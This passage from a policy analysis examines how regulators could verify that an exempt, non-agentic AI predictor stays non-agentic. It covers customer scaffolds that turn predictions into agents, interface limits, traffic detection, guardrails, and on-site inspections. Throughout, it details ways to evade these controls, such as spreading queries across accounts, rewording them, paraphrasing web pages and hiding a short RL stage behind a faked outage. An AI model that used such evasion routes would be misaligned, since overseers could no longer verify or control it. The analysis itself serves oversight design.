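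Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by substituting cheaper models, so its default settings are poorly suited to verifying an exemption. With those settings, a proof can pass even if nearly half of the computation is wrong. That is tolerable for catching a smaller model, which gets almost all of the computation wrong, but a converted model costs as much to run as the original and may differ from it in only a few layers. The inspectorate could lower the threshold to a tenth, at 6.6 times the proving cost, but a change affecting less than a tenth of the computation would still pass. Fingerprints from full recomputation are a better test for this purpose wherever both sides accept a trusted cluster.

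These methods check only the answers that the developer records. The gateway can help by releasing an answer from the building only if the inspectorate has already received its hash. A converted copy that the developer uses only inside the building sends nothing through the gateway, so the inspectorate has to find it through the ledger's record of internal inference.

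## Keeping the deployed model non-agentic when customers build on it

A customer can build an agent around the exempt model without changing its weights, and the model would still pass every check on its origin. Recomputing a sample of answers, for example, can show that the certified model produced them, but not what the customer's software did with them. To detect such an agent, the inspectorate has to look at how people use the model.

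### An agent built from predictions

Suppose a company's website has gone down and an employee writes a scaffold to get it working by 6 p.m. The scaffold repeats four steps:

1. It writes a description of the situation and collects 20 candidate actions, from a fixed list of commands or from a small model that anyone can download.
2. For each candidate, it asks the exempt model how likely the site is to be working by 6 p.m. if the operator does this next.
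3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the description.

In the first round, reading the error log might get the highest probability, 0.64, ahead of restarting the server at 0.31, deleting the cache at 0.22 and 17 other candidates. The scaffold reads the log, which shows that the disk is full. In the second round, deleting old backups gets 0.88, while restarting the server drops to 0.05. Reading a log repairs nothing, so it can score well only because the prediction takes into account the repairs that would follow. The probabilities therefore already include the planning, and the scaffold only has to pick the highest one.

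A 50-step task takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 queries. If each query contains 2,000 tokens, the task takes 2 million tokens, which cost $20 at the price of $10 per million assumed earlier.

Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude" such a use of the Predictor. They also exclude deliberate misuse by people and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their argument.

Fifty steps is a lot for the agents that companies were running in late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68% of deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before a human had to step in, and 47% took fewer than 5. A 10-step task would need only 200 queries, which could be mistaken for the queries an analyst makes in an afternoon.

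### Restricting the interface

The idea of making an AI safer by letting it only answer questions predates today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called such a system an Oracle AI, analysed several ways of controlling one, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One of their main worries was that a capable oracle could use its answers to trick or persuade people into giving it more control. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also accept that one may view a question-answering oracle as an agent that acts through its users.

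Restrictions designed for that problem assume that the people questioning the oracle want to keep it contained. A customer who builds a scaffold wants the opposite and will bypass any restriction that is easy to bypass. The obvious restrictions differ a lot in how much they would hinder this customer and how much they would burden everyone else.

The developer could return probabilities instead of free text, as LawZero plans to, so that a customer can't just ask for a plan. A customer could still build up text by having a small model suggest 20 next words and asking the developer's model how likely each one is, but a 500-word plan would then take 10,000 queries. This restriction wouldn't stop the website scaffold, which works entirely with probabilities. Honest users would also lose explanations, summaries and code, which are most of what people now pay to get from language models.

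Rounding the probabilities would interfere with the loop a little more. If the service rounded to the nearest 10%, several candidate actions would often tie for the highest probability. But a customer could break the tie by asking which of two actions is more likely to work. Rounding would also make the service less useful to an engineer who needs to know whether a risk is 0.1% or 2%, since both would round to 0%.

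Refusing to give the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, doesn't stop customers from building agents with it. In the website example, the employee's own software runs the commands, so the model itself needs no tools. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing agents to the people who run them, treats it as normal for the provider to host the model while the agent's software and tools run on the customer's machines, where the provider can't see them. The refusal mainly hurts honest users, whose forecasts would be out of date unless they supplied the latest news themselves.

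A ban on memory between calls is just as easy to get around, because the scaffold can store the history and send it again with each question. LawZero's Predictor has no memory of earlier queries, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a protection against strategies that depend on such memory. It is a reasonable protection against a hidden goal in the Predictor, but it doesn't stop a scaffold from supplying the history. For honest users, the main cost of the ban is paying to send the same documents repeatedly.

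Rate limits at least slow the loop down. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) collects the limits that large providers publish. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, so the 1,000 queries would take 67 minutes. The highest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so they would take 15 seconds. A cap of 200 questions a day would stretch the task to five days, but a chemist with 10,000 compounds to screen would have to wait 50 days. The employee could also get around the cap by opening five accounts and finishing in one day.

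A fixed delay on every answer separates the two much better. The scaffold can send the 20 questions of one round together, but it can't write the next round until it has acted and received the result. With a one-hour delay, the 50-step task takes at least 50 hours, while the chemist can send all 10,000 questions at once and wait one hour. A customer could try to save time by asking two steps ahead. If each action had three possible results, this would take 20 + 20 × 3 × 20 = 1,220 queries for every two steps, or 30,500 for the whole task, and would only halve the waiting time. A delay therefore works best with a cap on volume, which can be high enough not to restrict the chemist.

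Delaying the model's answers is useless against an agent whose task is slow anyway, such as one that negotiates a purchase over several months. It also rules out every legitimate use that needs a quick answer, including LawZero's planned use, checking agents' actions before they take them.

Limiting customers to approved types of question would address the loop more directly. Fornasiere and colleagues' restriction to factual questions wouldn't stop the website scaffold, which asks only factual questions. The developer could instead have each customer register a template, such as "Compound __ binds to protein __", and reject any question that doesn't fit it. Templates would make the model hard to turn into a general-purpose agent, but they would also reduce a general predictor to a collection of narrow ones. A looser rule might forbid only questions about the consequences of an action, but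 it would still block questions such as whether a treatment will help a patient or whether a dam will hold if the operator opens a gate.

The developer could also have a person read every answer before releasing it. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 answers for the website would take more than eight hours to review, and the reviewer would probably notice what the customer was doing. But if a million customers asked ten questions each a day, the developer would need over 10,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers would also tend to approve answers without reading them, a weakness shared by Osogami's limit on consecutive actions. Human release therefore makes sense mainly for small services that answer a few important questions.

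Scientific and forecasting customers could probably tolerate a combination of probability-only answers, a delay and a moderate cap. This combination would make agents slow and awkward to build, but it wouldn't prevent them.

### Checking the customers

The developer can also restrict who gets access. A rule on what customers may attach to the model has no effect unless someone finds out what they have attached.

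Identity checks come first, because without them a banned customer can return under another name. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all authenticate accounts and keep request logs, but that this falls short of the full checks regulators require of banks. OpenAI's usage tiers depend mostly on how much a customer has paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. These tiers may be adequate for managing credit risk, but OpenAI can't tell from them what a customer is building.

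For the exempt model, the developer should also require each customer to declare a purpose, an expected volume and the software that will receive the answers. Customers can lie, but the declaration gives auditors something to compare with the traffic. A chemist who registers 10,000 questions about compounds and then asks about server logs should have to explain the difference. The contract should forbid feeding answers into software that chooses actions, require resellers to impose the same terms on their own customers, and give auditors the right to inspect. Providers already have escalating penalties. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, goes from slowing an account down to suspending it and then closing it.

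Traffic analysis checks a customer's queries for the loop. The website scaffold sends groups of 20 questions that share a long description and a desired outcome and differ only in the proposed action. The next group's description includes one of those actions and its result. If that action is always the one with the highest probability, and the next group always arrives a second later, the customer is almost certainly running an agent. A person consulting the model about a difficult repair might produce the same sequence, but with minutes or hours between groups.

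A customer who knew about this test could spread the questions over several accounts, reword the descriptions or mix in questions about something else. Logs can also be missing. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and allows some customers zero retention, while Google's standard period is 90 days. An inspector following up a six-month-old suspicion would find no logs, so an exemption needs its own, longer retention rule.

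That rule would be unpopular, with good reason. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and it is unclear how much monitoring existing privacy laws would permit. Software could do most of the monitoring and show people only the suspicious sequences, but somebody would still have to store all the queries.

*Who Owns This Agent?* suggests a more active method. An investigator places recognisable content where an agent is likely to read it, within a known interval, and the provider searches its logs for the account that sent the content to the model. An inspectorate could use this to find software that reads live web pages and sends them to the exempt model. The method assumes an honest provider but needs no cooperation from the agent's owner. It would miss software that had another model paraphrase each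 page first.

Providers do catch forbidden automated use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a group using its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and claimed to work for a security company. Anthropic banned the accounts, although a small number of the break-ins succeeded. An inspectorate enforcing an exemption would have a harder job, because the customer it is trying to catch may be doing nothing harmful. Most providers are happy to sell companies agents that repair their websites, for example. The exemption would prohibit running the model in a loop even for that kind of work, and providers have little reason to look for such loops when they check for abuse.

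Audits are the only check that examines the customer's own software. An auditor can read the scaffold's code and run it on a test task to see whether it takes any action without a person's decision. It makes sense to start with the largest users. A customer running 10,000 of the 50-step tasks every day would send 10 million queries a day, which is hard to disguise as research by a small team. Small customers can also run agents, but not many at once.

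### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if few customers ran agents. Suppose the exempt model has a million customers and 1% of them run agents. The detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

| Customers | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Not running agents | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29,300 |

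Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged customers, or 32%, are running agents. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of customers who run agents, $s$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate among the others. To make 90% of alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

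Closing every flagged account would therefore punish two honest customers for each guilty one. Auditing the accounts would be fairer, but at ten hours per audit it would take 293,000 hours, or about 180 people working for a year. A second automated test could reduce the number of audits. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were independent, about 9,000 agents and 400 honest customers would still be flagged, and 96% of the flags would be correct. But two tests that examine the same traffic will often make the same mistakes. For example, an honest engineer who sends large batches of similar questions could easily fail both.

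The best remedy may be to have fewer customers. With 1,000 licensed customers instead of a million, and the same rates, the detector would flag about 29, and still only a third of those flags would be correct. But auditors could visit all 29, and over a couple of years they could visit all 1,000, including those the detector missed. The exempt model would then be a specialist tool for laboratories, forecasters and public bodies, which might not appeal to a developer hoping to recover the cost of 350 million chip-hours.

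### What providers can already do

Much of the technology for these checks already exists. Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing models while they are in use, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. These include counting the tokens in each query, tracing requests to accounts, limiting request rates, and suspending customers. Ansari estimates that two more are two to three years away. Another two need longer research, and one, measuring the energy each query uses, is speculative.

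Ansari cautions that a commercial foundation is not a finished regulatory tool. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked 7 of the 20 for readiness, agreeing on 5 and differing by one grade on the other 2. Ansari's rating of zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing longer research may already be too pessimistic, because Anthropic released FlashProve two months later, although it is still a prototype.

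How well the mechanisms work depends more on who they have to work against than on how mature they are. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 adequate against a customer with few resources, 6 against a moderately capable customer and 3 against a state. If the state deploys the model itself instead of buying access to it, Ansari rates none adequate and 17 inadequate. Such a state can host the model on its own machines, where nobody else's filters, logs or quotas apply.

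The remaining three get a partial rating: attestation by protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits. Even that is too high for the exempt model. Signed tool calls don't help if the model has no tools. Rate limits keep some value in Ansari's analysis because a deployer still has to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state that already has the exempt weights and enough chips doesn't need a platform. Only attestation might still help, and there are doubts about who controls the keys.

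When the inspectorate suspects the developer itself, it shouldn't rely on the developer's customer checks, because a company that wants to run agents on its own exempt model can switch off traffic analysis for internal accounts. Inspectors should treat the developer's own staff and software as customers, with the same declarations, delays and logs, and compare those logs with the ledger's entries for internal inference.

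### Scaffolds with a guardrail

LawZero would allow some agents, but it proposes to put any agency the system needs into explicit scaffolding code that people can audit, with the Predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one version, in which the scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. Before any consequential action, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. Should such a system count as exempt?

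There is a decent case for the law to treat a guarded scaffold better than an unguarded one. The guarded scaffold has a written goal that an inspector can read, and a neutral model has assessed the risk of each action. Most agents on the market have neither feature. If the law treated both kinds of scaffold the same, developers would have less reason to build the guardrail.

But the guardrail tests for harm, while the exemption depends on the system being non-agentic. In LawZero's example, a user asks if certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the scaffold withholds the number. The same guardrail would release all 1,000 answers to the website scaffold, because repairing a website is harmless. The customer would then have an agent even though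 the guardrail had worked as designed.

Harm that builds up over many small steps is also hard to control. The guardrail limits the increase in the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds). Suppose the limit is 0.01 per answer and the probability of harm starts at one in a million. A single answer can then raise the odds by at most about 1%. But if 1,000 answers each came close to the limit and the increases added up, the log-odds would rise by about 10. That would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and bring the probability to roughly 2%.

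Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but they leave the details to future work. A total of 0.1 spread over 1,000 answers would let each answer add only 0.01 percentage points of risk, and it seems optimistic to expect a predictor to measure risks that finely. The scaffold would also have to prevent customers from getting a new budget by opening a new account.

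Withholding an output is safe only if doing nothing is safe. It usually is when a system is answering a question, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system can't safely stop. Bengio and colleagues say that agents need a conservative default action for such cases, and somebody would have to design one for each task.

The guardrail's estimates will also be uncertain. The 2025 proposal would apply a stricter threshold when uncertainty is large. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving a range of probabilities and basing the decision on its upper end, with three outcomes: deploy, abstain or defer. For example, with a limit of 1%, a guardrail could release an action whose estimated risk was between 0.1% and 0.5%, block one between 2% and 4%, and refer one between 0.1% and 4% to a person. This is a sensible improvement, but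 it brings back the cost of human reviewers.

Experiments with other predictors give some idea of how well such guardrails work now. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions, agents informed by predictions, and agents constrained by them. Informing the agent changed its score for safe behaviour, out of 100, by between −3.4 points (Qwen3.5-27B) and +2.6 points (GPT-5.6-Terra). Constraining it worked better. Qwen's safety score rose from 76.8 to 85.1, while its task completion fell by 1.2 points. Terra's safety score rose by 5.8 points, while its task completion fell by 4.7. These predictors weren't Scientist AI, and a better one might do more, but an improvement from 77 to 85 is not a reason to stop regulating the agent.

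A guardrail can become the planner. Bengio and colleagues let the designer specify the harmful event, and the mathematics doesn't limit what it can be. If the designer of the website scaffold defines the harm as "the site is still down at 6 p.m.", the guardrail will block actions that make this more likely. With a strict enough threshold, the actions it allows form a plan for repairing the site. The version described in *AI Safety* also estimates benefits, which makes it easier to use the guardrail this way because the loop needs those estimates.

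It would be better to decide separately whether to exempt the model and whether to permit the scaffold. Using the Predictor as a guardrail doesn't change how the developer trained it, so the model can stay exempt. The scaffold and the model together are an agent and should need whatever licence the law requires for agents. A good guardrail would count in favour of the licence application. Each applicant would still have to make their own case for safety, because Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work and don't say in general which scaffolds would be acceptable.

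One standard approved use of the exempt model could be as a guardrail that checks the actions of an agent that already has a licence. The inspectorate would approve the list of harms to check for, and the interface would return only "allow" or "withhold", because a scaffold could use probabilities to rank its options. The guardrail should run on the developer's machines, because a customer who runs it can delete it. The agent needs answers in seconds, so the developer would have to exempt this service from any delay. Auditors should therefore look here first for customers who are using the guardrail to choose actions.

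## Carrying out inspections and deciding on incomplete evidence

Suppose that on day 90 of the declared run, all 100,000 chips stop training for 50 minutes. The developer reports a network fault, but the power meter shows the cluster drawing half its normal power throughout the pause. That power could have gone to network tests or to a short stage of RL. Even at a tenth of its usual efficiency, the cluster could generate and train on 1.5 million rollouts of 500 tokens each in 50 minutes. Re-running that part of the declared run can show whether the pause changed the exempt model, but the inspectorate has to send people to find out whether the chips spent the time training a copy.

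### From notice to finding

How much notice to give depends on what the developer could change before the inspectors arrive. It can't secretly alter records whose hashes it has already handed over, so inspectors can announce an audit of the code or data weeks ahead. But an employee could delete an undeclared copy of the weights in minutes, so after the unexplained pause inspectors should arrive within hours. They should also know the building's layout beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

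A national regulator would send its own staff. Under a treaty, the choice is between the other side's inspectors and those of an international body. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) studied 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under one of them, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes arms control between states from the IAEA's job of detecting when somebody diverts civilian nuclear material. Verifying the exemption is closer to the IAEA's job, because the activity is legal and the worry is diversion.

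Inspectors may be hard to recruit because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The declared run costs about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use. Twenty inspectors at $1 million each would cost about 3% of that. A fee on exempt runs could pay for them, provided it went into a general budget and not to the team inspecting the developer that paid it.

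Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can often just look for a substance. A total ban on RL removes some of this difficulty, since an inspector can look for a reward function instead.

On site, the team could divide the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Who examines it | What may leave the site |
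|---|---|---|
| Training code | Inspectors, on a computer with no network connection | Hashes and agreed notes |
| Data and weights | Programs on the trusted cluster | Pass or fail, and a few totals |
| Chip, power and repair logs | Inspectors, with the developer's staff present | Entries about the pause |
| Staff | Interviewers, in private | Answers to agreed questions |

Baker and colleagues treat letting inspectors read the code as a late step that breaches confidentiality. To verify the exemption, inspectors need to read the code from the start, because a few lines can separate permitted training from forbidden training. The weights are easier to protect. They take up 4 terabytes, so a thousand pass-or-fail results would reveal almost nothing about them, although a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. Inspectors will also remember some of what they read, and competitors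 would like to hire them, so their contracts should impose a waiting period before they join another AI company.

The developer may have good reasons for refusing a request, such as one for an unrelated project's code. It should then have a short time, perhaps a day, to offer another way of answering the same question, such as running a test on the trusted cluster. If it refuses the whole inspection, the inspectorate can end the exemption without proving anything about the pause. The inspectors' written finding should list everything they asked for and didn't get.

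### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has already had access of this kind. From August to October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed them, which includes metrics on pretraining and RL, training compute in each domain, and test scores for internal models. An inspectorate would want much the same information. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October, six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)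 lists independence among the requirements for such work, so evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers. Apart from exceptions flagged in the text, they removed nothing important to that report's conclusions.

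Readers of the November assessment therefore have to take much of it on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full version, and an inspectorate should have a similar arrangement. Its public report can leave out trade secrets if a court, or a second team from the other treaty party, can examine all the evidence under the same protections.

Even with full access, METR writes, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing has gone further than the science supports, because companies don't make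 structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. The exemption avoids part of this problem because whether RL changed the weights is a question of fact, even when the evidence is poor.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine inspections with technical checks in a scheme of six layers. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others. For the unexplained pause, they could contribute:

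| Layer | Evidence about the pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed log of the programs that ran | Current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | A sample of the traffic between servers | Nobody can yet confirm from traffic that only declared code ran |
| Power and other sensors | The chips' power draw | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | A report from someone who knew | Few people may know |
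| Interviews | Conflicting accounts of the fault | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or a secret source | Other states can't easily check it |

The layers can also protect one another. A developer would probably need hardware security specialists to falsify a chip's log. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, so the inspectorate could give most of the leading ones a way to report suspicious requests.

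Extra layers of verification don't help if they all leave the same gap. A developer that cheats will do so on whichever claim the inspectorate checks worst. For the exemption, that is probably the claim that the declared chips did no other work, because a useful RL stage is so short. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for violations that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so their hope that any one layer could be enough doesn't apply to a 50-minute RL stage.

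*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) groups the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It describes the three as complementary but not equally mature, and says that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The methods that rely on people need the least new technology, so an inspectorate could probably start with them.

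### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Training a large model usually involves hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%.

Far fewer people need to know about a hidden RL stage in a declared run, because the developer already has the chips, the building and a partly trained model. One engineer could pause the run and start another program, a second could prepare the tasks and rewards, and a manager could sign the fault report. Everyone else would see an outage. If five people knew, the same 1% chance each would give only a 5% chance of a report, and the developer would presumably have chosen those five for their loyalty. AI agents could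 do some of the work, so even fewer people would need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such agents to refuse and to report violations. Somebody could remove that training, but would then be another potential whistleblower.

A whistleblower programme has to reach these few people without exposing them. Secure messaging isn't enough if the developer can watch their screens. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send its relevant employees to an office that the inspectorate has secured. All visits would be the same length, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. If 300 employees came twice a year for 20 minutes, the visits would take 200 hours a year.

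Employees could also use the visit to check what the developer has declared about their own work. They would read the declaration on a computer while a representative of each side sat in the room, unable to see the screen. The inspectorate would take only a hash of it, to confirm that it matched the declaration the inspectorate had received. If the declaration listed a network fault on day 90, a network engineer who knew there hadn't been one could report the violation, even if nobody had told them about it.

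Whistleblowers also need a reason to risk their careers. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded them $600 million. Its awards are 10 to 30% of the fines that the tips contributed to. Such rewards can tempt people to make false accusations, so the inspectorate should pay only when it has confirmed a report independently. Both sides should also agree on what employees may disclose. Employees could be allowed to describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but not to hand over weights, data or code.

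Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to report it. Inspectors would separately ask the engineers on duty which part of the network had failed, who noticed and how they fixed it, then compare the answers with the repair log. People who know about the violation can rehearse a story, but colleagues who don't may remember the day differently. Honest people also forget details, especially after several weeks, so small contradictions shouldn't count for much. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because they could be abused.

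National intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But an agency that has intercepted a message about the pause may refuse to show it to anyone, and the accused state can call it a forgery. The inspectorate should use such a tip to decide where to look, then base its finding on evidence its own inspectors can confirm.

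### How often all the checks fail

Suppose the signed log, the power meter and the interviews would each miss 30% of hidden RL stages. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same stage is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7%. But a single cause could defeat all three. A small, loyal team might control the log, make the stage's power draw resemble a repair, and rehearse its answers. If there is a 10% chance of this, the combined miss rate becomes

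$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.027 \approx 0.124$$

or about 12%. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would reduce it only to 10.7%, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to 7.6%. The inspectorate should therefore prefer checks that fail for different reasons, such as a meter that only its own staff can open. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such checks fail against a developer determined to deceive them.

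More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, an honest developer has a 14% chance of setting off at least one. What an alarm means then depends on how likely cheating was beforehand:

| Chance of cheating before the checks | After at least one alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 41% | 1.6% |
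| 50% | 86% | 13% |

A government that trusts the developer and a rival that doesn't could therefore agree on every fact about the pause and reach opposite conclusions. If the inspectorate required two alarms, an honest developer would have a 0.7% chance of setting off that many, and two alarms would raise an initial suspicion of 10% to 92%. But this rule would miss 29% of hidden stages. It would make sense to ask questions after one alarm and reserve penalties for two.

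### How much doubt to accept

These calculations don't determine how much risk a government should accept. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* with the example of the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspections, which could also have been used for spying. The Soviet Union proposed three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the kind that required intrusive verification.

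An AI treaty could go the same way, with states agreeing to count chips but leaving out any exemption that requires inspectors to see code and data. Better technology won't necessarily prevent this, because, as Daley argues, improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Better analysis software finds more violations in the same records, but it also uncovers more secrets, so the inspected side has reason to share less. Opponents at home can then use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

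Panda also considers politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and warns against planning for the worst case. A government that always starts by assuming a 50% chance of cheating would still estimate a 13% chance after a clean inspection, and might never accept an exemption.

### Responding to ambiguous evidence

Before the run starts, the parties should agree on what counts as a breach and what happens after one. Baker and colleagues list responses that become steadily more costly. Adapted to the exemption, they would be:

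1. **Questions.** The inspectorate asks for the repair log and the names of the staff on duty. A standing commission of experts from both sides could resolve many such cases, as a study of arms control that Baker and colleagues cite recommends.
2. **A challenge inspection.** Inspectors arrive at short notice, interview the staff and search for undeclared copies of the weights. The developer also re-runs the six-hour interval containing the pause, and the trusted cluster checks randomly chosen steps. The re-run takes 600,000 chip-hours, or $1.2 million at $2 each.
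3. **Suspension of the exemption.** The cluster stops, and the inspectorate withholds its share of the key to the weights. Each day costs the developer 2.4 million chip-hours, or $4.8 million.
4. **A presumption of violation.** If the developer refuses access or still can't account for the pause, the exemption ends.

Governments may be reluctant to request a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nobody has invoked this right when a great power backed the violator. They suggest letting anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. The trigger has to be selective, because a run with twenty hardware faults shouldn't lead to twenty challenge inspections. For example, a pause in the run might count only if the power draw was also unexplained.

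The re-run may not match the recorded weights exactly, and the developer could blame rounding differences after the network repair. Without having to disprove this, the inspectorate can have the developer go back to the last checkpoint before the pause and train again from there. A day after the pause, this would waste about $5 million of computing. At the end of the run, it would waste 55 days of training, or $264 million, so doubts about the exempt model are much cheaper to settle early. Retraining doesn't help if the developer trained a separate copy, which inspectors would still have to find.

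A developer could also try to break the rule through a series of small incidents, none of which justifies a severe penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this. If false alarms occur at the rates above and independently across inspections, an honest developer would have less than a 1% chance of setting off alarms in five or more of ten inspections. The inspectorate could reasonably suspend an exemption after that many, even if the developer had an explanation for each one.
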